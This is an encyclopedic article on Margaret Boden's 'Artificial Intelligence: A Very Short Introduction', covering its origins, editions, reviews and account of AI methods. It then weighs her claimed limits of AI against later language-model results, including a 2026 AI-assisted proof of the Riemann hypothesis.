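# Margaret Boden's "Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction" (2018)

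## The book, its origin and its reviews

*Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction* is by Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who spent most of her career at the University of Sussex. Oxford University Press published it in August 2018 as number 575 in its Very Short Introductions, a series of pocket-sized paperbacks in which specialists explain their subjects to newcomers. Boden covers the history of artificial intelligence (AI), its main methods and what they could not yet do, and then the philosophical debates over whether a machine could be intelligent, creative or conscious.

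The text takes up about 150 pages, in seven chapters:

1. "What is Artificial Intelligence?", on the aims of the field and its early history
2. "Generality as the Holy Grail", on the hope of a single system that can reason, perceive, use language and learn across the whole range of human tasks
3. "Language, Creativity, Emotion", on attempts to program all three
4. "Artificial Neural Networks", on AI loosely modelled on brain cells
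5. "Robots and Artificial Life", on machines that borrow from insects and computer models of living things
6. "But is it Intelligence, Really?", on whether a machine could be intelligent or conscious
7. "The Singularity", on the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and go on improving themselves

Chapter 2, the longest, fills 38 of 172 pages in the Polish translation, and the last two chapters, which are mostly philosophy and forecasting, fill 50. That is a lot of philosophy for a primer on a technology, and Boden's education partly explains it.

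### From medicine to AI

Boden meant to be a psychiatrist. According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), she took degrees in medicine and philosophy at Cambridge, taught philosophy at Birmingham for three years, and then went to Harvard to study psychology. There she found *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, an early attempt to apply ideas from computing across psychology. In the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*, her colleague Steve Torrance quotes her as writing that the book changed her life. Another colleague, Phil Husbands, traces her interest further back, to the 1951 Festival of Britain, where the teenage Boden saw the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, small robots that steered themselves around a light. The tortoises appear in chapter 1 of her *Very Short Introduction*.

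Boden joined Sussex as a philosophy lecturer in 1965, helped set up its Cognitive Studies Programme in the early 1970s, and became founding dean of the school of cognitive and computing sciences that grew out of it. She died on 18 July 2025, aged 88.

By 2018 Boden had been writing introductions to AI for four decades. Her first, *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977), contained no computer code, but Harvard, MIT and the Open University made it a set text, according to a university profile, *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*. Husbands remembers trying to explain a type of algorithm to her with equations on a blackboard. She made him explain each equation again in plain English, and told him always to do that if he wanted a wider audience.

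Boden drew more on *Mind as Machine* (2006), her two-volume history of cognitive science. In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), an interview about the new book, she said that the less room a writer has, the harder it is to decide what matters. It helped that she had already made most of those decisions in the 1,300-page history, which she said "captured my life's work". She also credited her odd route through medicine, philosophy and psychology for her ability to write about AI as she did, and called herself "a very, very queer fish".

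### The 2016 hardback

Boden had already done most of the condensing for the Very Short Introduction in *AI: Its Nature and Future*, which Oxford published in June 2016. Oxford lists the 2018 paperback as "First published in hardback as AI: Its nature and future". Both have the same seven chapters in the same order, and only the title of chapter 2 was reworded, from "General intelligence as the Holy Grail". Some of the material is older. Hindawi's Arabic edition, *الذكاء الاصطناعي*, credits one of the three figures, a monkey trying to reach some bananas, to page 387 of Boden's 1977 book.

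The 2018 book is a shortened reissue, so most of it describes the field as it stood in 2016 or earlier.

The trimming is visible in the opening chapter, in a passage on what Boden calls virtual machines. A virtual machine is the information-processing system that a programmer has in mind when writing a program, and that people have in mind when using it. For example, the designer and users of a word processor think of it as dealing in words and paragraphs, though the program usually contains neither. In the 2016 text, she first describes an orchestra. The instruments have to work, and their wood, metal and catgut have to obey the laws of physics, but the audience listens for melodies and harmonies and has no interest in those workings or in the vibrations of the air. Similarly, she argues, anyone who wants to understand AI should attend to the processing and mostly ignore the hardware.

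The orchestra passage is missing from Boden's *الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024), the Egyptian publisher Al-Mashreq's translation of the 2018 text, but it is in Boden's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2020), from the university press in Łódź. The Polish edition gives the 2018 book as its original, but its cover has the 2016 subtitle and it seems to contain much of the 2016 text. Two more passages are in the Polish edition but not the Arabic. One explains that programming languages come in layers because hardly anyone can think about a complicated process as patterns of ones and zeros. The other explains how computer models help with scientific theories. Writing a theory as a program tests whether it is clear and coherent, and running the program brings out consequences that its inventor may not have noticed. Whether the theory is true depends on evidence about people or animals, but even finding out that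 it is false can teach something.

Translations are imperfect evidence of what an English text says. In the Arabic translation, Boden calls it fortunate that military drones roam the battlefield, while the Polish lists them among the less pleasant uses of AI. Still, a careless translator is more likely to garble a sentence than to omit three whole passages and leave the surrounding text reading smoothly. The omissions look like an editor's cuts, made to fit the series.

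Losing the lines on models is more serious than losing the image of the orchestra, because those lines were the shortest statement of why a psychologist would want to write programs.

### Two aims

Boden opens by saying that AI "seeks to make computers do the sorts of things that minds can do". People call some of these things, such as reasoning, intelligent, but not others, such as seeing. All of them use psychological skills like perception, prediction and planning, so she treats intelligence as a structured space of many different abilities rather than a single scale.

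She then gives the field two main aims. The technological aim is to get useful things done with computers, sometimes by methods quite unlike the ones minds use. The scientific aim is to use AI's concepts and models to help answer questions about human beings and other living things. She writes that most people in the field care about only one of these aims, though some care about both.

Her history of the field uses the same distinction. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace foresaw that Charles Babbage's unbuilt calculating engine could handle symbols of any kind and even compose music, but her aim was only technological. Alan Turing, the mathematician who in 1936 worked out what a general-purpose computing machine could do in principle, had both aims. He wanted machines to do useful things normally thought to need intelligence and to model what goes on in living minds.

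Boden clearly favours the scientific aim. She credits AI with giving psychologists and neuroscientists a new question about the brain, which is what it does and what kinds of information processing would let it do that, in addition to how it works. She also thinks that trying to build minds has shown them to be much richer than psychologists used to suppose. On this view, psychologists can learn how much an everyday task demands when a program fails at it. It therefore makes sense for an introduction to AI to include a chapter on language, creativity and emotion, and to return near the end to what intelligence is.

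Boden accepts that many AI researchers want efficient technology and have no interest in how minds work. But she holds that progress towards general AI will need a deep understanding of the mind's computational architecture, or how its many processes fit together. If engineers could get most of the way there without that understanding, the book's balance of topics would look rather different.

### What reviewers made of it

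Oxford's page for the 2018 paperback has four lines of praise under the label "Review from previous edition". Barbara Kiser in *Nature* called the book a "masterclass". Mark Greener in *Fortean Times* found it accessible "even for the complete AI novice". Jack Copeland, who directs the Turing Archive for the History of Computing, thought it a wonderful read, and Robert Colvile wrote in *The Spectator* that Boden "really knows her stuff". Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller, prints the same four lines beside the 2016 hardback. All of this praise is for the earlier book, but the two editions share so much text that reusing it is fair enough, provided the reader notices the label.

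The *Spectator* line comes from a much cooler review, *Dancing with robots* (2016), in which Colvile covered three books together. He liked Boden's focus, and said she defined cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) better in a throwaway paragraph than Thomas Rid had in the 400 pages of *Rise of the Machines*. But he expected people who wanted to understand the modern world to come away baffled. He wrote that once Boden turned technical, she offered "perilously little purchase for the general reader". He also complained about the number of brackets, and recommended *Thinking Machines*, by the journalist Luke Dormehl, to his readers.

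Other reviewers who discussed the hardback at any length also admired it but found it dense. Information Research's *Book and Software Reviews* called it "quite astonishing" that Boden had covered the field in 169 pages of text, but warned that the tightly packed arguments were "not an easy read". The reviewer thought chapters 6 and 7 were the crucial ones, and wanted the book on the reading list of every information science, cognitive science and computer science programme. Physics World's *An artificial threat* (2016) described it as "short but information-dense" and singled out the last chapter as insightful.

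PJ Moar, in Autonomous State's *AI* (2018), was less patient with the book. Moar found it breezy and compared Boden's style to Marmite, the yeast spread that people proverbially love or hate. Moar thought readers might be thankful the book was short, and would get more satisfaction from Nils Nilsson's much longer history, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. Moar did recommend Boden's book to young researchers and technology writers, and thought future historians would value it as first-hand testimony.

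The 2018 paperback drew much less notice. One of its few reviews, litcritpop's *Margaret A. Boden "Artificial Intelligence"* (2021), is a warm post on a book blog. The blogger had feared the book would be too advanced but found it lucid. The parts the blogger found memorable were the robots modelled on insects, Boden's balanced discussion of consciousness, and her doubts about offering robot companions to lonely old people.

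A blogger found the book lucid, while Colvile, reviewing it for the *Spectator*, found it baffling. The cuts may explain a little of the difference, but the two readers also wanted different things. Colvile wanted a guide to the technology then arriving in people's lives, whereas the blogger mostly enjoyed the philosophy and ethics, where Boden has room to argue. The passages that pack in the history are hard going for anyone. In chapter 1, Boden introduces seven pioneers of cybernetics in one sentence, each with a profession, and then gives most of them a paragraph. Her asides in brackets can be charming, as when she sets the old puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river and tells the reader to try it with coins, but Colvile was right that there are a great many of them.

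### Translations, teaching and further reading

Boden's books have been translated into more than twenty languages, according to the University of Sussex. This one is available in at least Polish and Arabic. The Polish edition had an academic editor, Piotr Fulmański, and its text defines a virtual machine differently from Boden, as an emulation of a physical system, which is a more usual sense in computing. Boden says that programming languages are virtual machines, but a footnote in the Polish edition says only that one can regard them as such.

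There is less evidence that the book is used in teaching. The Palestinian university Al-Quds keeps the Al-Mashreq translation in its online repository, and a Ghanaian university's repository lists Boden's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) in English. These repositories make the book available to students but do not show that anyone assigns it, and there is no record of it having a place in teaching comparable to that of the 1977 book at Harvard and MIT.

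Boden recommends nine books for further reading, with a comment on each, and Hindawi's *قراءات إضافية* ("Further reading") reproduces them in English. The list begins with *Mind as Machine* and includes the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and a less technical handbook edited by Keith Frankish and William Ramsey. Blay Whitby's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* deals with social, legal and moral questions that Boden thinks people too often ignore. Her advice "Know your enemies!" accompanies Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the classic philosophical attack on AI.

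Nothing on the list is later than 2014. For neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, Boden recommends a 1989 book by Andy Clark, but concedes that today's networks are much more complex than the ones in it. She also notes that *Mind as Machine* covers every topic in the Very Short Introduction at greater length, except the singularity and deep learning. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was already behind most of the excitement about AI when the paperback came out.

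## How the book explains the methods of AI

Boden bases her account of AI's methods on the idea of virtual machines, and one computer can run many kinds of them. A neural network, for example, works in parallel, with many units active at once, but it usually runs on an ordinary computer that carries out one instruction at a time. Boden insists that the parallel machine is still real, because it makes things happen. When an AI program does something unexpected, its programmers rarely suspect the hardware and instead look for the cause among the events in the virtual machine.

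Boden concludes that AI advances when somebody designs a better virtual machine. Faster computers help, and some virtual machines need them, but the speed is useless without a well-designed virtual machine to run. She adds that a method guaranteed to work in principle may still need more time or memory than anyone has.

She sorts AI's virtual machines into five types:

- Symbolic AI, also called classical AI or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), applies explicit rules to symbols. It is good at planning and reasoning.
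- Artificial neural networks are good at recognising patterns and at modelling parts of the brain.
- Evolutionary programming makes random changes to programs and breeds from the most successful. It can produce designs that no engineer would have thought of, and it throws light on biological evolution.
- Cellular automata are collections of units that each change state by simple rules, depending on the states of their neighbours. They show how living things can form patterns without a central plan.
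- Dynamical systems change continuously, in ways that differential equations describe. Biologists use them to model how an organism takes shape.

Researchers often use only one of the five types of AI, though some build hybrids. Boden thinks that understanding the whole range of the mind will take all five, and perhaps others.

### Search and heuristics

Symbolic AI turns a problem into a search. The programmer describes the situations that can arise, which together make up the search space, and the actions that lead from one situation to another. The program then looks for a route from the starting situation to the goal.

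One of Boden's early examples is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the late 1950s. It could tackle any problem that its programmers managed to express as goals, subgoals and actions, including the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three missionaries and three cannibals are on the left bank of a river with a boat that holds two. All six have to get across, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings (M is a missionary, C a cannibal):

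| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | MMM CCC | – |
| 1 | CC go over | MMM C | CC |
| 2 | C comes back | MMM CC | C |
| 3 | CC go over | MMM | CCC |
| 4 | C comes back | MMM C | CC |
| 5 | MM go over | M C | MM CC |
| 6 | M and C come back | MM CC | M C |
| 7 | MM go over | CC | MMM C |
| 8 | C comes back | CCC | MMM |
| 9 | CC go over | C | MMM CC |
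| 10 | C comes back | CC | MMM C |
| 11 | CC go over | – | MMM CCC |

The sixth crossing is the difficult one. Four people are now on the right bank, and somebody has to row back. If one missionary goes, two cannibals outnumber the missionary who stays. If one or both cannibals go, they and the cannibal on the left bank outnumber the lone missionary there. Two missionaries could return together, but that would only undo the fifth crossing. So one missionary and one cannibal have to go back, which leaves two people on the right bank. The seventh crossing brings the number there back to four, but with one more missionary and one fewer cannibal than before, and the remaining crossings are easy.

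Boden says that people find the puzzle hard because somebody has to go back to get across. Anyone who measures progress by the number of people on the far bank will resist the sixth crossing, and a program that uses the same rule of thumb will get stuck there. A computer can avoid this by trying every possibility, since there are only 32 ways to arrange the people and the boat, and 12 of them break the puzzle's rule.

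A chess program can't try every sequence of moves, because the possibilities multiply with each move. It therefore needs heuristics, rules that direct the search towards some parts of the search space and away from others. Boden's example is "protect your queen", which is good advice in most games but disastrous in a few. The order of the rules also matters, because a program that considers the queen before the pawns will explore different moves from one that starts with the pawns. Very effective heuristics tend to fit one narrow problem, so programmers can seldom reuse them for others, which is partly why AI became so specialised.

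Even brute-force search needs heuristics. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed 200 million positions a second. According to Boden, it generated every possible move for the next eight moves and then used heuristics to choose the best. Heuristics can fail, so it still lost a game to Kasparov. The arithmetic suggests that its search was less exhaustive than this description implies. If a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, there are over two trillion ways to play the next eight, counting both players' moves. Checking them all at Deep Blue's speed would take about three hours, but a tournament player has only minutes. Deep Blue saved most of that time by skipping lines of play that could not have changed its choice.

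### Plans and rules

Planning means you don't have to think about everything at once. Boden compares it to packing for a holiday. You have to find your things, perhaps buy sun cream, and decide whether to lay everything out on the bed or put each item in the suitcase as you find it. Wanting the clothes to go in last, so that they don't crease, partly decides how you pack.

A planning program needs a list of possible actions, the conditions that must hold before each action, and heuristics for deciding what to do first. If the conditions for a selected action do not yet hold, the program makes meeting them a subgoal, which may lead to further subgoals. Afterwards, the user can trace any action back to the goal it served. Early planning programs treated subgoals as independent and made no allowance for changes in the world while the plan was being carried out. Boden says later programs can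 combine plans that interfere with each other and revise them as circumstances change.

Other symbolic programs consist of IF–THEN rules rather than an explicit sequence of steps. Each rule comes into play whenever its IF part is true. Boden imagines a child who wants to leave a room but can't reach the door handle. Two of the rules are roughly "IF you want to open the door and are not tall enough, THEN ask a grown-up" and "IF you want to ask somebody for something, THEN go up to them". The plan "walk to the grown-up, ask, leave" results from the rules, though nobody has written it. When several rules apply, the one with the most detailed condition takes priority, so a rule for cooking roast beef with Yorkshire pudding is chosen over a rule for roast beef.

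Newell and Simon showed that just 14 rules were enough to solve puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. (The answer is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.) Some of the rules set goals or directed attention to a column, while others detected false starts and went back to repair them. In the 1970s, programmers used the same format for expert systems, which gave specialist advice. MYCIN matched a patient's symptoms to infectious diseases and suggested antibiotics. Programmers could add a rule at any time without rewriting the rest, but in a large system it was hard to notice when a new rule contradicted an old one.

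Boden is keen to show that symbolic AI is still relevant. In *On deep learning, artificial neural networks, artificial life, and good old-fashioned AI*, an interview for the blog of her publisher, Oxford University Press, she said that symbolic AI pioneered ideas "that are still crucial in state-of-the-art AI", among them heuristics and planning. Her best evidence comes from the US Department of Defense, long the main funder of AI research, which reported that automated planning of logistics in the first Iraq war had saved more money than the department had ever spent on AI.

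### Neural networks

The networks that interest Boden most represent a concept such as "cat" as a pattern of activity across the whole system, whereas in a symbolic program one can usually point to the place that stands for it. Each unit in the network responds to some tiny feature, such as a patch of colour at one point in an image, and takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Because of this distributed representation, such networks cope well with messy evidence and can recognise a pattern from a fragment, much as people recognise a tune from its first few notes. If some units fail, the network's performance gets gradually worse, while a symbolic program may stop altogether.

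A typical network has a layer of input units, one or more layers of hidden units and a layer of output units. Every connection has a weight, which Boden puts between −1 and +1. Activity in one unit makes activity in the next more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. Learning consists mostly of changing the weights. When an output is wrong, it is hard to know which weights to change, because the hidden units contributed to the error but nobody has specified what their activity should have been.

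Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the output. Boden explains it without equations, but a small example makes it clearer. If an output unit should have had an activity of 1 but reached only 0.6, its error is 0.4. A hidden unit that feeds it through a weight of 0.5 receives an error of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Another, with a weight of −0.2, receives −0.08. The first unit should have been more active and the second less. The full calculation also allows for how sensitive each unit is to a small change in its input. If a hidden unit feeds several output units, the algorithm adds up the errors it receives from them. It repeats this process layer by layer back to the input, adjusting the weights along the way. After many examples the errors become small.

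For years researchers mostly used backpropagation with a single hidden layer. Deep learning uses many hidden layers, and each one finds patterns in the output of the layer below. In a network that processes images, the lowest layers detect contrasts of light and dark, the next layers detect edges and simple shapes, and the highest layers detect whole objects.

Boden's main example is a 2012 Google experiment. Researchers linked 1,000 computers to run a network with over a billion connections, and fed it 10 million unlabeled images taken at random from YouTube videos. After three days, one unit had learned to respond to cats' faces, at least when seen from the front, and another to human faces. Boden doesn't explain how errors could be calculated when nobody supplied the right answers. The researchers trained the network to reconstruct each image from its own internal code, so the images themselves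 were the right answers. Much of today's AI also uses its training data this way.

The result revived an old argument about whether the brain has "grandmother cells", which respond only to the sight of one particular thing. Boden doubts that a brain could acquire a cat cell the way Google's network did, because backpropagation sends information back along the connections it arrived by, while real synapses carry signals in only one direction.

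Boden's description of deep learning was already slightly out of date in 2018. She describes networks whose layers learn one at a time, without labels, before backpropagation fine-tunes the whole network. Geoffrey Hinton's group had revived deep networks that way in 2006, but by 2018 most engineers trained all the layers together. The history of deep learning also fits poorly with her view that design matters more than speed. She told Oxford University Press that the underlying ideas were over twenty years old, and that huge advances in computing power and data storage had made them practical.

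### Evolution, cells and equations

Boden gives the remaining three types less space, though she obviously enjoys them. An evolutionary program starts with a set of candidate solutions, which may be useless or even random. It makes chance changes to them, such as altering a symbol or swapping a sequence, and scores the results against a measure of success. The best candidates become the parents of the next generation. A few poor ones may also survive, in case they contain a change that proves useful later.

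At Sussex, researchers used this method to design an electronic circuit that would oscillate. They got a primitive radio receiver instead, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The result depended partly on how close the monitor was and on a soldering iron that somebody had left plugged in, and the team never managed to repeat it. Boden uses the story against the claim that a computer can only rearrange possibilities its programmer has already laid down. The example supports her point only because the circuit was a physical object that could pick up influences from the room, and she accepts that a program cut off from everything outside it couldn't have done the same.

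Boden presents cellular automata and dynamical systems mostly as tools for biology. In 1952 Alan Turing used equations to show that chemicals that react and spread at different rates can turn a uniform mixture into regular peaks and troughs of concentration, and he suggested that an animal's stripes might begin this way. He had too little computing power to take the idea far. About forty years later Greg Turk, an expert in computer graphics, ran Turing's equations in succession, freezing the result of one before applying the next, and produced leopard spots and a giraffe's network of lines.

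### How the field split

Boden thinks AI's methods diverged for social reasons as much as scientific ones. In the 1950s the people who modelled reasoning and the people who modelled adaptive behaviour went to the same conferences, and some did both. From about 1960 those interested in life mostly stayed with cybernetics, while those interested in mind turned to symbolic computing. Those who favoured networks cared about both brains and minds, but they studied how associations form more than reasoning, and ended up on the cybernetic side. The symbolic camp used logic and the cybernetic camp used differential equations, which made it harder for them to talk to each other. The symbolic camp's early successes, press coverage and the arrogance of some of its members caused a good deal of jealousy and indignation.

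Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, attacked the perceptron, a network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had announced in 1958. In the late 1960s they proved that simple perceptrons could not compute certain elementary things. The standard textbook example is a unit that should turn on when either of two inputs is on, but not both. Each input alone must be enough to push the unit over its threshold, but then both together will also push it over, so no choice of weights will work. Adding a hidden layer solves the problem. The proofs covered only networks without one, but Minsky and Papert guessed that larger networks would fail too, and most of the field believed them.

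Funding for neural networks dried up. Boden says the two critics intended this, though they later denied it. Networks came back in 1986 with backpropagation and hidden layers, and this time the symbolic researchers were told that their approach had failed. In 1988 the US Department of Defense admitted that it had been wrong to neglect neural networks and began to fund them generously.

Boden concludes that different questions need different methods and that some need a mixture, so she sides with neither symbolic AI nor neural networks. In *GOFAI*, a handbook chapter, Boden (2014) had already called it a mistake to use "AI" to mean only symbolic AI, and she told Oxford University Press that it was equally a mistake to say symbolic AI had failed. As an example of a mixture, she describes a theory of everyday action by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice and the psychologist Donald Norman, in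 which habits compete automatically while a conscious supervisor plans and corrects. Neural networks model the habits, and symbolic AI models the supervisor. The theory accounts for slips that are common after brain damage, such as going upstairs to change clothes and getting into bed instead.

Boden also counts DeepMind's Atari-playing program as a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic AI, which is questionable because it mainly combined deep learning with trial and error. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, would have been a better example. It searches a tree of possible moves, as a symbolic program would, but uses neural networks for its heuristics.

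### What the balance leaves out

In the Polish edition of Boden's book, chapter 2 has 38 pages, mostly on symbolic AI but also on vision and machine learning. The chapter on neural networks has 24 pages, and the one on robots, evolution and self-organisation has 18. This division is reasonable for a book about what AI has taught us about minds. As a guide to how AI worked in 2018, however, the book already favoured older methods, and the imbalance is severe for a reader in 2026 because it doesn't explain transformers or large language models.

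Boden could hardly have included transformers. Researchers at Google introduced them in June 2017 as a method of machine translation, and few people outside the field noticed. She did add a chess victory by DeepMind's AlphaZero from December of that year. Her closest mention of language models is a one-sentence remark, in brackets, in the chapter on neural networks that recent systems can sometimes predict the next word in a sentence.

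ChatGPT, Claude and their rivals are based on predicting the next word. Their underlying model, a transformer, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and mixes in information from them in proportion. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention can bring information about the trophy to the word "it". After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by backpropagation on enormous quantities of text, where the right answer is the token that came next. They then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings,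 and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

The transformer fits one of Boden's five types of AI, the neural network. It has distributed representations and many layers, and it learns by backpropagation, which she describes. Its main novelty is attention, which calculates the links between tokens separately for each text, whereas in the networks Boden describes, training sets how strongly one unit affects another.

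A trained model's behavior is harder to classify. When the model writes out a solution step by step, or writes a program and runs it, it handles symbols in sequence, much as the General Problem Solver did. In Boden's terms, this is a symbolic virtual machine running on a neural network, which runs on a digital computer. She thought human brains combined sequential and parallel virtual machines, and that human-level AI would have to do the same. Her idea of layered virtual machines fits language models better than her list of five types of AI.

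## What the book said AI could not do

Boden discusses both empirical and philosophical limits of AI. In Chapters 2 and 3, she describes what programs could not yet do, which anyone can check by trying them. In Chapter 6, she asks whether a program that did everything a person can do would really understand anything, or be conscious. She writes that search engines find associations between words without understanding them, and adds that she means this as an empirical point, not a philosophical one. Advances in AI have since made most of her empirical claims out of date, but the philosophical questions are about as open as they were in 2018.

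### General intelligence

In 2018 Boden saw no sign of human-level general AI, despite decades of attempts. Douglas Lenat started the CYC project in 1984 to give a computer common sense. By 2015 it had 62,000 relations for linking concepts, but it could not see or handle metaphor. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that began reading the web in 2010, collected 90 million candidate beliefs in five years without learning that a string can pull an object but not push it. DeepMind's Atari player came closer, since one algorithm learned many different games, but it could not master those that needed long-range planning. Deep-learning enthusiasts said that complex reasoning would take new paradigms, which Boden took to mean that they had no idea what to do.

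Long tasks are now less of an obstacle for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about five minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Newer models manage longer tasks. The same models translate, interpret photographs and answer medical questions. Boden's claim no longer holds for work at a computer, though it holds better for physical work, where robots are still much less versatile than people.

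Boden also thought that general AI would need something like emotion. Her example is MINDER, a program from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's group that simulates a nursemaid alone with several babies, who get hungry and crawl towards ditches. The nursemaid has to drop one task for a more urgent one and remember to come back to it. As the number of babies grows, she copes worse, much as an anxious person would. Boden concludes that emotions help to schedule competing goals, and calls the unfeeling Mr Spock of *Star Trek* an evolutionary impossibility. Today's software agents also interrupt tasks and return to them, although nobody programmed anxiety into them, so either training has produced something that does the same job as anxiety or scheduling goals doesn't require it.

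### Words without meaning

Early researchers assumed that a program would have to analyse grammar to understand language. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in the early 1970s, could parse a question about how many eggs you would have used in a cake if you hadn't found out that your grandmother's recipe was wrong. But grammatical analysis was too fragile for ordinary text, and statistical methods replaced it. A translation program could tell a river bank from a savings bank by looking for nearby words like "water" or "money". Boden granted that the results were often good enough to use but thought the programs had little sense of what was relevant.

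Her best illustration involves Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One clue asked for two disciples of Jesus whose names are popular for babies and end in the same letter. Watson immediately found Matthew and Andrew. The human champion reached the same answer, but he first thought of James and Judas and rejected them because he didn't think Judas was a popular name for a baby. Boden points out that Watson did not go through these steps. In her 2018 interview, she was blunter about programs that write prose, saying "They don't understand language at all." She said they used canned phrases or statistics about which words tend to appear together.

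As an empirical claim, this has aged worst of all. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini was given the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs the same way, within the contestants' time limit. It scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Knowing which words go together would not be enough for that, because one wrong step invalidates a proof, however natural it sounds.

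*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also gives evidence from inside a model. Anthropic's researchers asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found activity representing Texas as an intermediate step to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. A bare association between the words "Dallas" and "Austin" would not produce that change.

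### The frame problem

Boden connects AI's trouble with relevance to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first described while working on how robots might plan. She explains it with a picture of a monkey, a box and bananas hanging out of reach. A person sees at once that the monkey can get the bananas by pushing the box under them and climbing up.

A program that reasons by logic also needs to know what each action doesn't change. Pushing the box moves the box and the monkey. Unless somebody has told the program that pushing the box doesn't move the bananas, it can't conclude that they will still be there when the monkey climbs up. With 4 possible actions and 50 facts about the room, it could need nearly 200 such statements, one for each fact that each action leaves unchanged.

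Programmers can avoid most of this with a blanket rule that anything an action is not known to change stays the same, but then someone must think of every change in advance. In Boden's picture, a dotted line surrounds the scene, and the usual solution relies on the assumption that nothing outside the line matters. Suppose a rope runs from the box, over a beam, to the bananas, so that pushing the box lifts them higher. A program that has no information about the rope will have the monkey climb the box, only to find the bananas out of reach. A person would probably notice the rope, and would not stop to consider the colour of the walls.

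Boden's favourite example of the frame problem is a question about picking blackberries. If a man of 20 can pick ten pounds in an hour, and a woman of 18 can pick eight, how many pounds will they pick together? The answer is probably not 18. They might pick more because they are showing off to each other, but she thinks they would more likely pick less. Somebody who knows only arithmetic has no reason to think of this. She says a program can avoid the frame problem only where all the consequences of every action are known, as in some technical fields, and that claims to have solved it are very misleading.

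Language models work without lists of what stays the same, because they have learned in training what usually matters. An agent that edits a large program has to judge what else its change will affect, so METR's results are also evidence of how well models judge relevance. But this judgement can fail unexpectedly. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. When it was offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Boden's claim holds in part, because nobody has found a general rule for relevance, but the lack of one stops programs far less often than she expected.

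### Two plus two, and the Riemann hypothesis

Boden thought that relevance also limited what AI could create. She distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an accepted style, and transforming a style by changing its rules. Computers can easily pair ideas, but she says few programs did it well because hardly any of the pairs are worth having. She also doubted that neural networks could be exact, joking that a network would give the sum of two and two as very probably four.

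On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859 that the number of primes below any number stays very close to a certain estimate. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 21 November independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted all of it.

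According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Boden's definition would make this combinational creativity, and the problem had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. The headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) gives the AI all the credit, whereas Williams gives it to the mathematician. Alpöge's account supports neither. Boden's view that creative AI still relied on human judgement therefore holds in part, since a person chose where to look. Her joke about two plus two does not hold, although an old-fashioned symbolic program made the proof certain, and she had always favoured combining such programs with other kinds of AI.

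### Seeing, drawing and folding

When Boden wrote, face recognition was 98 per cent accurate if the face was upright, well lit and not partly hidden. She thought it depended on these conditions because vision programs did not represent three-dimensional space, including what a profile is and how one object can hide part of another (occlusion). The Mars rovers used special tricks to handle the obstacles that their designers expected.

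Meta's SAM 3D, released in November 2025, builds three-dimensional models of objects from a single photograph, filling in the far sides and any parts that other objects hide. People preferred its models of real objects and scenes to those of rival systems by at least five to one. SAM 3D can show an object in profile from a photograph of its front, so this claim is now out of date.

Boden also said that AI could not reliably use diagrams to solve problems, as people do when they look for a proof in geometry or sketch something on the back of an envelope. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 could answer 78.6 per cent of the reasoning questions in CharXiv, a test about charts from scientific papers, where people scored 80.5 per cent. But reading somebody else's chart is easier than thinking with your own sketch. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 Olympiad geometry problems in 2025, more than an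 average gold medallist would, often by adding points and lines to the figure. It wrote these as symbols, however, and did not use a drawing. Her claim therefore holds only for solving problems by sketching.

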